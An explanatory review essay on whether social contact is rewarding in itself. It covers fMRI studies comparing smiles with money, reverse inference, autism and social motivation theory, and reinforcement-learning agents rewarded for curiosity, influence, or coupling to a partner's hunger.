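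Research on mice has found a fairly clear physiological cause for the renewed interest in contact after three days alone. Touch is the signal, and two groups of cells respond to its presence or absence. This partly answers Murayama and Jach, who warn that comparing social needs with hunger gives the false impression that social needs have clear physiological causes. But even after five days alone, an hour with their sisters satisfied the mice. Baumeister and Leary were writing about lasting relationships between people who care about each other, and an hour of pleasant company doesn't make up for losing one of those, such as a marriage.

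## Brain responses to social and non-social rewards

Researchers can rarely switch cells on and off in people, as they did in lonely mice. Ruff and Fehr (2014), in *The neurobiology of rewards and values in social decision making*, note that methods for stimulating the brain without surgery mainly reach its surface, while much of the reward system lies deeper. Most human evidence therefore comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of activity in each part of the brain. Experimenters have used it to test whether the brain responds to a smile or a good reputation as it does to money.

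### Playing for coins and smiles

Many of these experiments use the *monetary incentive delay task*. In the version used by Baumeister, Moessnang and colleagues (2023), in *Processing of social and monetary rewards in autism spectrum disorders*, each trial has four steps:

1. An arrow appears. If it points upwards, the participant can win something on this trial. If it is horizontal, she can't.
2. She waits in front of a black screen.
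3. The screen flashes, and she presses a button as fast as she can.
4. If she was fast enough and a prize was on offer, she sees a two-euro or two-pound coin. Otherwise she sees a blurred image.

The *social incentive delay task* is the same, except that the prize is a picture of a smiling woman. Each task lasts five minutes and has 15 trials with a prize and 15 without.

The delay lets researchers separate waiting for a reward from getting it. To measure anticipation, they subtract the brain activity that follows a horizontal arrow from the activity that follows an upward one. To measure the response to the reward, they subtract the activity on trials with no prize from the activity when the coin or smile appears. Many researchers treat the first difference as a measure of wanting and the second as a measure of liking.

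Studies of brain responses to rewards look mainly at the striatum, especially its lower part, the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens. Good evidence links this area to expected reward. In *Neural mechanisms underlying reward processing and social cognition* (2025), the ventral striatum's response to the first signal rose step by step with the amount of money a participant could win.

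The ventral striatum also responds to surprise about rewards. In learning theory, the *reward prediction error* is δ = r − V, where r is the reward received and V is the reward expected. Someone with an even chance of winning two euros or nothing expects one euro on average, so a win gives an error of 2 − 1 = +1 and a miss gives 0 − 1 = −1. Dopamine cells in the midbrain signal this error to the striatum. A strong striatal response can therefore mean that a person expects something good or that an outcome was better than expected.

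### Money and a good reputation

Izuma, Saito and Sadato (2008) compared brain responses to money and approval in the same people. Participants gambled for money in one task, and in the other they read positive words that other people had supposedly chosen to describe their personalities. Both rewards activated the striatum, especially the left caudate nucleus, and the response there increased with the value of either reward.

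That is evidence that one area responds to both money and praise, but fMRI can't show single neurons. It measures activity in small blocks of the brain called *voxels*, often about three millimetres across, each containing a great many neurons. A voxel could respond to both rewards because the same neurons respond to both, or because some of its neurons respond to money and others to praise.

Wake and Izuma (2017) reanalysed the data to test whether money and approval produce the same pattern of activity across voxels. They used a program that learns to recognise rewards from this pattern and weights each voxel by how much it helps. If the patterns are the same, the weights for money and approval should match closely. Matyjek and colleagues report that the correlation between the two sets of weights was fairly small, and infer that some neurons in the caudate respond to both rewards while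 others respond to only one.

Wake and Izuma themselves emphasised the overlap in *A common neural code for social and monetary rewards in the human striatum*. The two readings are compatible if some neurons respond to both kinds of reward. But a small correlation is hard to interpret without knowing how closely two sets of weights for money alone would match, since brain scans are noisy and even those would not match perfectly. If the correlation between them were also small, the difference between money and approval might be mostly noise.

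### One system or two

Ruff and Fehr describe two hypotheses about how the brain values social things. According to the *extended common currency* hypothesis, the same neurons assign value to everything, whether it is a friend's approval or a new bicycle. The information they use comes from other brain areas, which differ between social and non-social things because judging whether a friend approves requires working out what she thinks. According to the *social-valuation-specific* hypothesis, evolution produced separate neurons for social value, which do the same kind of calculation as the neurons for non-social value and may be right next to them.

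Finding that money and praise activate the same area doesn't rule out the second hypothesis, because the two kinds of neuron could be neighbours. The first hypothesis also predicts that the shared value area will communicate with different parts of the brain depending on whether the choice is social. An experiment on charity found a pattern like this. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, varied with how much people chose to give, and during these choices it was linked to activity in two areas that may help judge how deserving a charity is.

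Learning experiments also support a common currency. In one, people learned which options led to happy faces and which led to money. For both kinds of reward, the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (an area in the lower middle of the frontal lobe) produced similar signals for the value of an option, the reward and the prediction error. In another experiment, the orbitofrontal response to attractive faces predicted how much money a participant would spend to see more of them. This is better evidence of value than a brain response alone, because participants gave up money to see the faces.

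Other results favour separate systems. Money and erotic pictures activated different parts of the orbitofrontal cortex. Some prediction errors also occur outside the usual reward areas. For example, an area of the temporal lobe responded when people learned that someone's romantic interest in them didn't match their own.

A drug experiment gives stronger support for a specifically social process. In a *trust game*, one player hands money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second player decides how much to give back. Players who learned that a partner had betrayed their trust became less trusting, and their caudate and amygdala became more active. Oxytocin greatly reduced both changes, and neither occurred in a lottery with the same stakes. This shows that people learn from betrayal in a special way, but not that they have a special system for enjoying company.

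Ruff and Fehr add that few experiments have varied the size of both social and non-social rewards and measured how much people enjoyed them. Without those steps, a difference in brain activity may mean only that participants liked one reward more. The evidence is fairly good that the two kinds of reward activate many of the same brain areas, but it doesn't establish how many of the same neurons respond to both.

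### How a smile differs from a coin

Even a reliable difference between a smile and a coin might have nothing to do with one of them being social. Matyjek and colleagues list four other ways in which they differ:

| | Smile on a screen | Coin on a screen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tangibility | Nothing to hold | Stands for money the participant can hold |
| Primacy | Primary, on their classification | Secondary |
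| Timing | Arrives at once | Payment comes after the experiment |
| Duration | Lasts as long as the picture | Lasts until she spends it |

If smiles and coins activate different brain areas, the difference might reflect how the brain treats social rewards or how it treats immediate ones. Earlier research has linked several such properties of rewards to differences in brain activity.

Timing also makes it harder to separate anticipation from receipt. Some experimenters have used a smiling face to signal that a smile is on offer, which gives participants the reward during what should be the anticipation phase. The arrows in Baumeister and colleagues' version avoid this problem. The coin creates the opposite problem, because participants who see it have won money but don't have it yet, so their response may still be anticipation.

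The rewards may also differ in size. In *Your smile won't affect me* (2023), the ventral striatum responded while participants waited for a smile but not while they waited for money. Participants also rated the faces as more rewarding than the pictures of wallets that stood for money, so the difference may reflect the size of the reward rather than whether it was social. In *Blunted ventral striatal reactivity to social reward* (2024), the ventral striatum responded to both kinds of reward.

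The pictures used to show rewards can also complicate comparisons between social and non-social rewards. *Neural Correlates of Reward Processing* (2025) found that waiting for any of the rewards studied activated the upper part of the striatum, but that receiving them mainly activated areas towards the back of the brain, including visual areas. Faces are more complex than coins, so a difference in brain activity when participants receive these rewards may partly reflect what they are looking at.

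Matyjek and colleagues suggest comparing smiles with pleasant smells, which are also immediate and intangible. Juice could replace money, since a thirsty participant can drink it on each trial. Experimenters can also match the size of the rewards by asking people what they would pay for each. Social rewards can still be studied in a scanner, but the popular comparison between smiles and coins is a poor one.

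### Believing that someone is there

In an incentive delay task, whether participants see a smile depends only on how fast they press a button. In *Why we interact*, Pfeiffer, Schilbach and colleagues tested something closer to an encounter, in which participants exchanged glances with an animated face while an eye tracker followed their gaze.

On each trial, the participant made eye contact with the face, two objects appeared, and she looked at one of them. About half a second later, the face looked at either the same object or the other one. After five trials, she had to say whether another person or a computer program had been controlling the face. She had met the supposed partner before the scan, but the program always controlled the face. The researchers varied how often the face followed her gaze, from zero to five times in each set of five trials.

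In the first half of the experiment, participants believed the partner knew nothing about their task. The more often the face followed their gaze, the more often they thought it was a person. In the second half, they believed the partner was trying to help them tell the difference. They then took any consistent behaviour as a sign of a person, even if the face looked away every time.

When participants judged that they had been interacting with a person, their ventral striatum and orbitofrontal cortex were more active than when they thought it was a computer. In the first half, activity in the ventral striatum during the first two trials predicted the judgement. In the second half, this activity built up over the five trials. Participants said afterwards that they had enjoyed the human encounters more.

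Since no person ever controlled the face, the difference must have come from what participants believed or from how the face moved. These are hard to separate in the first half, because the face followed participants' gaze more often when they thought it was human. People may enjoy having their gaze followed, or they may just enjoy controlling something. This explanation works less well for the second half, where a face that consistently looked away also counted as human. But in that half, recognising a person meant that the partner's attempt to help had succeeded, and participants may have enjoyed solving the puzzle.

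Pfeiffer and colleagues suggest that the early striatal response reflects a desire to interact and the orbitofrontal response reflects the pleasure of doing so, but they call this speculative. They scanned 32 people but analysed only 20, after excluding some for moving too much, for problems with the eye tracker or for not believing the story. They always ran the two halves of the experiment in the same order. The experiment is reasonable evidence that people's reward areas can respond when they believe they are interacting with a person, though it needs repeating with a real partner.

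Other experiments fit that conclusion. Rilling and colleagues (2002) had people play a game in which both players do better if they cooperate. Mutual cooperation activated the ventral striatum when the partner was human but not when it was a computer. Báez-Mendoza and Schultz report that the striatum responded most strongly when people shared winnings with a close friend, less when they shared with a stranger, and least when they shared with a computer. But some studies of competition against a human opponent found no such response.

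In *Increased frequency of social interaction is associated with enjoyment enhancement* (2016), 38 adults played a ball-tossing game, and their right ventral striatum became more active when the others threw them the ball more often. The paper concludes that simple interaction is rewarding in itself, but it also links the response to a positive self-image. Participants who got the ball more often may reasonably have inferred that the others liked them, so the reward could have been approval, as in Izuma and colleagues' experiment, rather than interaction.

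### From an active brain area to a motive

Inferring what someone feels or wants from which part of her brain is active is called *reverse inference*. It is only as good as the area's record of being active for that reason and no other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an area is active in 80% of experiments where people receive a reward and in 40% of those where they don't. If a new experiment was equally likely to involve a reward or not, and the area is active, Bayes' rule gives the probability of a reward as

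(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.67.

The activity has raised the probability from 50% to 67%, which is useful but far from proof. Reward areas also respond to other things. For example, the caudate became more active in players who had just learned that a partner had cheated them.

It is much harder to conclude that someone values another person as an end, because the striatum also responds to money, which people want for what it will buy. The same problem arose when people talked about themselves in a scanner. If the striatum is active 80% of the time whether people want something as an end or as a means, the calculation becomes 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.5, so seeing it active doesn't change the probability. After people spend a day alone, their midbrain's response to pictures of people socializing is ambiguous in the same way.

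The same problem affects experiments on generosity. According to Ruff and Fehr, the ventral striatum is more active when people choose to give to charity than when they have to. But the presence of observers also changes its response during such choices, and the size of this change correlates with the change in people's behaviour. The activity could come from pleasure at helping, an expected gain in reputation, or both. The ventral striatum can also respond to another person's misfortune. In one experiment, people watched someone receive painful shocks. Those whose ventral striatum was more active while they watched were less likely to take some of the shocks themselves, and this depended on whether the victim belonged to their own group or a rival one.

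A brain area that responded only to things people want for their own sake would solve the problem. Matyjek and colleagues mention that some research links the anterior insula, a fold deep in the side of the brain, specifically to intrinsic rewards. But the insula also responds when people feel pain or watch someone else smell something disgusting, and in *Blunted ventral striatal reactivity to social reward*, it responded to the chance of winning money. To show that any area signals intrinsic value, researchers would first have to use people's behaviour to find out which things they want for their own sake, then test whether the area responds only to those.

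### Autism as a test case

If some people responded normally to money but weakly to other people, that would be good evidence for a separate social reward system. Psychologists have looked for this pattern in autism, a developmental condition involving differences in social communication and repetitive behaviour or intense, narrow interests.

The *social motivation theory*, which Chevallier and colleagues set out in 2012, predicts such a pattern. It holds that autistic children find other people less rewarding from early in life, so they pay less attention to people, get less practice at understanding them, and later have trouble working out what others think. Rival theories hold that the difficulty with understanding people comes first and causes the low motivation.

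*Reward processing differences in autism* (Unruh and Mosconi, 2026) reviews the evidence. At 12 months, autistic toddlers turn towards faces or the sound of their own names less often than toddlers with other developmental delays. Low attention to social cues also predicts a later diagnosis. Autistic people tend to look longer at objects and patterns than at people, and some experiments found that autistic people learn more slowly from social rewards than from money. The theory predicts these differences, but where someone looks is weak evidence of what they value, as it was for newborns looking at faces.

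Brain scans should be a more direct test. Clements and colleagues (2018) combined earlier studies in a *meta-analysis*, a statistical summary of many experiments. But only three of the studies with social rewards separated anticipation from receipt, and studies in this field had typically scanned between 13 and 39 people per group. Baumeister and colleagues then ran both incentive delay tasks with 212 autistic people and 181 others, aged between 7 and 30. The table gives the striatal responses of autistic participants compared with the others:

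| | Clements and colleagues | Baumeister and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waiting for a social reward | Lower | Lower |
| Waiting for a non-social reward | Higher | Lower |
| Receiving a social reward | Higher | No reliable difference |
| Receiving a non-social reward | Lower | No reliable difference |

The larger study doesn't support a specifically social deficit, because the response was lower for money too. There may still be a small difference between the two rewards, since the test for a difference came fairly close to significance. Unruh and Mosconi describe this study as largely consistent with the meta-analysis, but they mention only its result for social rewards. When the result for money is included, the study and the meta-analysis differ on whether the reduced anticipation is specific to people.

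The average difference in Baumeister and colleagues' study was also modest, at about 0.4 standard deviations. If the responses follow a bell curve, about a third of autistic participants had a stronger response than the average person in the comparison group. Participants with more autistic traits did not have weaker responses, and the autistic group pressed the button as quickly and accurately as the comparison group. The reduction was clearest in autistic people with few symptoms of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), which most earlier studies hadn't measured.

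A stranger's smile may be a poor test, though. Unruh and Mosconi consider an experiment with pictures chosen for each participant the strongest support for the theory. As the theory predicts, autistic people's ventromedial prefrontal cortex responded less strongly than non-autistic people's to familiar faces, but about as strongly to favourite objects. *Autistic traits modulate neural and behavioral responses to social vs nonsocial rewards* (2025) also reports a difference that depends on the kind of reward.

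Other experiments with more meaningful social rewards suggest the opposite. In *Social-interactive reward elicits similar neural response in autism and typical development*, McNaughton, Kirby and colleagues (2023) report that autistic and typically developing participants had similar brain responses to a rewarding interaction. In an experiment on self-control that Unruh and Mosconi describe, social rewards improved the performance of autistic young people more than that of others. If they didn't value such rewards, they should have improved less.

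Strong responses to objects are not unique to autism either. *Altered reward system reactivity for personalized circumscribed interests in autism* (2018) reports that rewards based on participants' own interests activated reward areas more strongly than social rewards did when autistic and non-autistic people were analysed together.

Autism research also shows how flexible reverse inference can be. Baumeister and colleagues interpret a weaker response as less wanting. *Reward responsiveness in autism and autistic traits* (2023) found that autistic people had stronger brain and bodily responses to both social and non-social rewards, with no difference in behaviour. It interprets the stronger responses as a sign that the brain processes rewards normally but less efficiently. Either interpretation may be right, but if researchers can read a weak response as low motivation and a strong one as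 inefficiency, brain activity alone can't confirm that autistic people value rewards as much as others do.

Jaswal and Akhtar (2019) challenged the theory's starting point, arguing that someone can appear uninterested in other people without being uninterested, and that researchers should take seriously what autistic people say about their wish for company. Unruh and Mosconi give possible reasons for the mismatch. An autistic person may avoid eye contact because it makes her anxious, or because she finds it easier to listen without also watching a face. She may not answer to her name because she is absorbed in something else or struggles with unpredictable situations.

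Loneliness is the best evidence for this reply. In 2010, Krach and colleagues wrote that autistic people are less interested in relationships and so don't experience how rewarding these are. Yet many autistic people report a strong interest in others, and some are very lonely, which suggests that they want company. An unpleasant encounter may also discourage someone without reducing her wish for a better one. When researchers gave participants real touch and flavoured drinks instead of pictures, autistic people responded more strongly than non-autistic people in brain areas that process sensation, but not in reward areas. Some autistic people may find company overwhelming rather than unrewarding.

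Defenders of the theory can reply that autistic adolescents and adults report less social interest on average, even if many report a lot. Differences in attention also appear too early for years of awkward conversations to have caused them. Reduced social motivation may explain some autistic people's behaviour, but the evidence is now against treating it as a general feature of autism. Research on autism also has not clearly identified people whose response to money is intact but whose response to other people is not.

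## Simulated agents rewarded for social contact

A programmer can give a simulated agent a candidate reward, let it learn, and see whether it ends up spending time with others, whereas a brain scan can't show which reward makes a person seek company. If the agent does spend time with others, that reward is enough to produce the behaviour, at least in that simulated world. People may still have a different reward, since more than one might produce the same behaviour. A failure is even harder to interpret, because the agent may have learned badly or a slightly different version of the reward might have worked.

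### Curiosity on a play mat

A baby who babbles at her father may have a special drive to communicate, or she may be curious about everything and find him the most interesting thing in the room. Oudeyer and Kaplan (2006), in *Discovering communication*, tested whether general curiosity could be enough. They doubted that an inborn drive to communicate or a need for food and comfort could explain why children keep learning more complex language once simple sounds get results.

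Researchers put a robot dog, Sony's AIBO, on a play mat with a cloth "elephant ear" it could bite and a hanging toy it could hit. An "adult" robot stood out of reach and copied the dog's sounds in a lower voice, but only when the dog was facing it. The dog's reward was learning progress, the fall in its prediction errors in similar situations. The dog's program did not distinguish the adult from the toys, or the dog's own voice from its legs.

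Each run took about half a day. In most runs, the dog began by moving at random, then practised one kind of action at a time, often on the wrong object, such as trying to bite the adult. Next it learned to bite the ear and hit the toy. Finally it concentrated on making sounds at the adult and listening to the replies. Sounds probably came last because their pitch and length vary continuously, which makes them harder to predict than the reading of a sensor that registers only whether something is in the dog's mouth.

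Curiosity was therefore enough to make the robot dog "talk" to the adult robot. But Oudeyer and Kaplan acknowledge that they designed the play mat to make communication special, since sounds did nothing except get a reply from the adult. The dog should also have lost interest once the adult's replies became predictable, though a parent may keep a child interested by setting new challenges. Oudeyer and Kaplan don't claim that curiosity is a child's only motive.

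Doyle, Shader and colleagues (2023), in *Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents*, compared several kinds of curiosity by putting a virtual infant in a room with two balls and a caregiver. If the infant pointed at the caregiver, the caregiver started a game of hide-and-seek. If it pointed at one ball, the caregiver rolled the ball to the infant, and if it pointed at the other, the caregiver threw the ball around the room. The infant could start only one game per episode. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which it started each game, averaged over three training runs.

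| What the infant's reward measured | Hide-and-seek | Rolling | Throwing | Any game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (random actions) | 30 | 9 | 0 | 39 |
| Surprise | 7 | 64 | 2 | 73 |
| Uncertainty | 38 | 35 | 14 | 87 |
| Novelty | 15 | 53 | 23 | 91 |
| Learning progress, version 1 | 23 | 14 | 4 | 42 |
| Learning progress, version 2 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 14 |

Rewards for novelty and uncertainty led the infant to involve the caregiver in about nine out of ten episodes. Rewards for learning progress, which had worked for the robot dog, did little better than random actions in one version and much worse in the other. Whether curiosity is enough to make the infant involve the caregiver therefore depends on which formula for curiosity the programmer chooses.

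The infant also seems to have been at least as interested in the balls as in the caregiver. Only the reward for uncertainty made hide-and-seek, the one game without a ball, more common than with random actions. The infant that sought surprise usually got the caregiver to roll it a ball, then spent most of the time knocking the ball back and forth between its own arms.

In a second experiment, Doyle and colleagues varied how often the caregiver responded. Infants with attentive caregivers became better at predicting difficult scenes involving people and objects, which supports the idea that a responsive person is a good source of learning. *Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines* (2023) describes a related experiment in which artificial fish developed social preferences through curiosity, without any built-in reward for company.

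### A partner, a shadow and a fixed object

Fernando and colleagues think people are curious about others and also want others to understand them. To test rewards for this second drive, they simulated the *perceptual crossing* task, which psychologists had developed for people.

In the human version, two people each use a mouse to move a cursor around a circle. Each person feels a buzz when their cursor crosses the partner's cursor, a fixed object that only they can feel, or a "shadow" that follows the partner's cursor at a constant distance. Both people feel a buzz when their cursors cross, but the partner feels nothing when someone crosses their shadow. The shadow therefore moves exactly like the partner but doesn't respond. Harlow's work with monkeys at the window lacked this control. People still spend most of their time interacting with each other.

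Earlier programmers had produced the same behaviour by selecting simulated agents for staying close to their partners. But a program can apply that rule only if it is given the identity of the partner. Fernando and colleagues wanted rewards that an agent could calculate from its own actions and sensations. Their agents moved around a circle of length 1 in steps of 0.05, or stayed still, for 100 steps per episode. Each agent received its own position, its last action and reward, and whether it had just crossed something, but not what it had crossed.

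For the drive to understand, each agent had a predictor that guessed whether the next step would bring a crossing. If p is the predictor's confidence in its guess, the agent's reward was

- 1 − p if the guess was right;
- pⁿ if the guess was wrong.

When n is 2, a right guess made with a confidence of 0.6 earns 0.40 and a wrong one earns 0.36. At a confidence of 0.95, a right guess earns 0.05 and a wrong one earns 0.90. An agent with a good predictor therefore gains most by finding situations in which the predictor is confident but wrong. Fernando and colleagues compare this to a scientist who designs an experiment to contradict a strong prediction.

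Averaged over five training runs, this reward produced no overall preference for the partner. The agents interacted mainly with each other for a short period around the 200th round of training, but this preference disappeared. They earned reward faster with the partner or its shadow than with the fixed object. However, they could also keep causing prediction errors without a partner, by moving away from an object and coming back to it.

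Fernando and colleagues then replaced curiosity with three versions of a drive to be understood.

The *imitation* reward compares the first and second halves of an agent's last ten steps. The agent earns a reward if it makes a pattern of crossings by moving and then senses the same pattern while still, as if the partner had copied it. It also earns one if it senses a pattern while still and then reproduces it.

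The *influence* reward is based on *mutual information*, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, so the partner doesn't have to copy the agent exactly. If an agent has two equally common ways of moving and the partner always responds differently to each, the mutual information is 1 bit. If the partner's responses are unrelated to the agent's movements, it is 0. The program calculates mutual information over the last 20 short stretches of interaction, then subtracts the value for only the first 15 of them. The difference is the reward, so the agent gets more when recent exchanges have strengthened the connection. A corresponding reward, which Fernando and colleagues call *impressionability*, encourages the agent to let the partner influence its movements.

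For *anticipation*, they kept the influence and impressionability rewards but made each agent's actions lag two steps behind its observations. To respond in time, an agent had to act before it saw what its partner did, like someone finishing a friend's sentence.

With each of these rewards, the agents crossed each other more often than they crossed shadows or fixed objects. Their exchanges were stereotyped under the imitation reward and more varied under the influence reward. With the delay, they moved around the circle together, sometimes stopping and catching up. Removing the reward for impressionability did not change how often they met, because the agents took turns influencing each other.

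The preference for the partner over the fixed object follows almost directly from the rules. An agent can earn the imitation reward only when it detects a crossing begin or end while it is standing still, and a fixed object can't cause that. The shadow is a better comparison because it moves, and agents did earn a little reward from it. But the partner can't detect an agent crossing its shadow, so nothing prompts it to stay and respond.

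The failure of curiosity here also does not extend to every curiosity reward or environment. The agent is rewarded for confident mistakes for as long as its predictor keeps making them, whereas learning progress rewards only improvement. The circle is a very bare environment, where the only thing to learn about a partner is when the next buzz will come. Doyle and colleagues' caregiver could do much more, and two forms of curiosity were enough for the agent to involve it in nearly every episode.

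The rewards also don't measure understanding. An agent would earn the imitation reward even if a machine that understood nothing echoed its movements after a short delay. The circle contains no object that both agents can attend to together, so the simulation covers the turn-taking in Tomasello's account of shared intentionality but not the shared attention.

*Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (Fernando, Banarse and Osindero, 2025) cites deaf children who grow up without sign language as evidence that people have such a drive. The neurologist Oliver Sacks described Joseph, an eleven-year-old who started school with no language and seemed to yearn for one. When such children are together, they invent their own signs. This is good evidence of a strong desire to communicate, but these children have spent years with people who respond to them and have seen others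 talking, so they may want language partly for what it would get them.

### Influence with and without a purpose

*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) describes a precursor to the influence reward. The agents played two games in which players gather apples and are each tempted to let the others do the cooperating. An agent's reward was r = αe + βc, where e came from apples, c measured its influence on the other players, and α and β weighted the two.

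To calculate c, the program asks how another player would have acted if the agent had done something else. Suppose the other player is 90% likely to go left after what the agent actually did, but only 50% likely when the program averages over everything the agent might have done. The influence is the distance between these two sets of probabilities:

0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.53 bits.

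If the other player would have gone left half the time regardless, the influence is zero.

Groups that included agents with this reward gathered more apples in both games. In one case, an influential agent learned to move only when it was going after an apple, so its movement signaled to a player who couldn't see the apple that one was nearby. Jaques and colleagues also let agents send messages, and in one game the messages worked best when the part of the program that chose them was rewarded only for influence. Listeners were rewarded only for apples, so they had no reason to act on a message unless it helped them find some.

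Influence through actions has no such safeguard. Jaques and colleagues accept that an agent may be able to influence others without cooperating, as a person can by blocking a doorway. Fernando and colleagues object that the apple games already gave the agents something to coordinate about, so the games don't show agents interacting for the sake of interaction.

The earlier experiments in the circle had no outside reward such as apples, but a final experiment added one for one of the two agents, A. A received +1 for every step the other agent, B, spent in one half of the circle and −1 for every step B spent in the other. Only A knew which half was which, and B received no points for being in either. With the influence and impressionability rewards, A learned to guide B to the correct half by interacting with it. Without them, B didn't cooperate. Removing only the impressionability reward made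 A less successful. In this experiment, B was rewarded only for contact with A, while A could also use contact with B to earn points.

Under Oudeyer and Kaplan's version of Berlyne's criterion, the imitation and influence rewards on the circle are intrinsic as well as internal. They are calculated by comparing patterns of action and sensation, regardless of what the patterns mean. Unlike the face detector in the earlier example, they don't single out one kind of object. Yet an agent usually needs a partner to earn them, so a reward can depend on others and still be intrinsic by this criterion. However, the agent would find a new partner, or anything else that responded in the same way, just as rewarding. Jaques and colleagues' reward is harder to classify, because their program has to specify which objects count as other players.

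Researchers still use the word "intrinsic" loosely. *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (2026) gives each agent a share of its preferred neighbours' payoffs and calls this an intrinsic reward, although the reward depends on particular payoffs, as hunger depends on food. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a reward intrinsic if the agent can compute it from what it has observed in its lifetime, without hidden facts about the environment. By that definition, Jaques and colleagues' reward became intrinsic only in a later experiment, where each agent estimated the other players' probabilities by watching them. In the first experiment, the program read those probabilities directly. The definition is about where the agent gets its information, so it can't show what the agent is pursuing.

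*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) rewards agents for *empowerment*, or control over future states. An agent that maximises its own empowerment treats others as interference, while one that maximises another agent's can behave altruistically. Here too, the altruism comes from the programmer's choice of whose empowerment to reward.

### Feeding a hungry partner

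Caring about a partner's welfare is different from seeking interaction. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) and *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), Yoshida and Man investigated what would make a simulated agent share food. They based the task on experiments in which capuchin monkeys passed food to each other through a mesh.

One agent, the possessor, has food and can eat it or pass it on. Its partner can only wait. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low on each step, and only food restores it. If either agent stays low for ten steps in a row, the episode ends.

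The possessor earns reward for reducing a homeostatic drive, D, which is 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. Yoshida and Man compared four conditions. The possessor either regulated only itself, could also observe the partner's energy, had its drive *coupled* to the partner's, or had both the observation and the coupling. The coupled drive was

D = D(possessor) + 0.5 × D(partner).

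Suppose the possessor's energy is high and the partner's is low. These are the average values of D one step later, so lower is better for the possessor:

| | Possessor eats | Possessor passes the food |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own drive only | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Coupled drive | 1.55 | 0.37 |

An agent concerned only with its own energy should eat, because passing leaves it with a 10% chance of going hungry, while a coupled agent should pass. The agents learned to behave this way in 20 training runs per condition. Those that regulated only themselves rarely shared, even when they could see the partner's hunger. Coupled agents kept both themselves and the partner alive for long periods, but they fed the partner too often if they couldn't observe it. Those that could were better at passing food when the partner needed it.

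In this task, observation alone could hardly have led agents to help, because eating is always best for an uncoupled agent holding the food, even when it knows its partner is hungry. Another of Yoshida and Man's experiments is more informative. Two agents moved around a field, and either could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other fed it. A selfish agent therefore had some reason to keep its partner alive, since it might need rescuing later. The uncoupled agents still didn't learn to help, but they may have failed to discover such a distant benefit.

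Yoshida and Man conclude that helping requires a motivation beyond each agent's own homeostasis. Their experiments show that coupling is enough to produce helping, but not that it is necessary. Agents might also help because they expect help in return, or because someone rewards them for it.

Real animals can't read each other's energy levels, so in a further experiment the agents had to infer them. Each agent's internal state produced an outward "expression". The possessor learned which of its own expressions went with which states, then used this to interpret its partner's expressions. In a corridor where the possessor had to fetch the food, agents that only observed their partners kept the pair alive for about 350 steps. Coupled agents lasted about 2,100, and those with both coupling and observation lasted up to 2,800. Coupled agents still lasted about 1,600 steps without learning to read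 expressions, which Yoshida and Man can't fully explain.

An egoist would object that coupling merely makes the partner's hunger the possessor's own. The possessor reduces its own drive, and the partner benefits because the programmer has linked that drive to the partner's hunger. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) comes close to this description when it interprets the result as extending the boundaries of the self to include others.

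Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, responds to a related objection, that coupling is just a reward for the partner's welfare. Sanyal argues that the partner's state only disturbs the agent's own regulation and never enters its goal as a separate term. To make every step of the calculation open to inspection, Sanyal built a small agent that plans without learning. In a one-step version of the task, the agent switched from eating to passing when the coupling strength reached about 0.91. It stopped helping when Sanyal cut the coupling or gave it a false reading of the partner's energy. In a corridor, weaker coupling was enough when energy use was low, but no tested strength saved the partner when energy use was higher.

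That defence doesn't work, because one of the quantities the agent tries to minimise is the coupled distress, which is its own distress plus a fraction of its partner's. The goal therefore includes the partner's distress. The same is true of Yoshida and Man's agents, since rewarding an agent for reducing D is exactly equivalent to rewarding it for the fall in its own drive plus half the fall in its partner's. Removing an openly altruistic reward would also stop the helping, so Sanyal's tests can't distinguish the two descriptions.

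This equivalence also weakens the egoist's objection, because if the two descriptions give the same reward, the formula can't show that the agent is really serving itself. As Butler pointed out, a desire can belong to someone without being about them. The part of D that makes the agent share food depends on the partner's energy and would fall just as much if somebody else fed the partner. In that respect, the agent resembles Batson's empathic participants, who were just as pleased when relief came without their help.

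These simulations don't include Batson's other test, an easy escape. An agent that infers hunger from its partner's expression could be given the option of looking away. If the program treated an unseen partner as satisfied, looking away would reduce the agent's drive as much as sharing food does, without the agent giving up any food. An agent that took this option would be avoiding its own discomfort. If the program kept track of the partner's hunger when it was out of sight, looking away would not reduce the drive. The term "homeostatic coupling" covers both kinds of agent, so it doesn't specify whether looking away would work.

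Yoshida and Man call homeostasis an intrinsic motivation, but the coupled drive is extrinsic by Berlyne's criterion, as hunger is. The drive also does not reward company itself, so the agent gains nothing by staying once its partner has eaten.

### Approval that outlasts the caregiver

An agent can also acquire a social reward by learning. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) wanted to explain how children keep doing what their parents approved of after the parents have left the room. An ordinary reinforcement learner gives up a behaviour once it is no longer rewarded.

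In one simulation, an agent moved around a grid of 25 squares, one of them green. It lost 0.045 points for each step forward, and a caregiver gave it 0.4 points of approval when it reached the green square. After 6,000 episodes, the caregiver left. With no approval to gain, an ordinary agent only lost points by walking, and it soon stopped going to the square.

Another agent had an *internal social reward* model, a network that learned to predict how much the caregiver would approve of each action in each situation. Its total reward was

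U = Rₑ + P × Rₛ + (1 − P) × Rᵢ,

where Rₑ is the cost of moving, Rₛ is the caregiver's approval and Rᵢ is the network's prediction of that approval. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 when she is absent. For a successful last step with the caregiver there, the agent receives −0.045 + 0.4 = 0.355. If the network has learned well, it receives about the same after she has gone.

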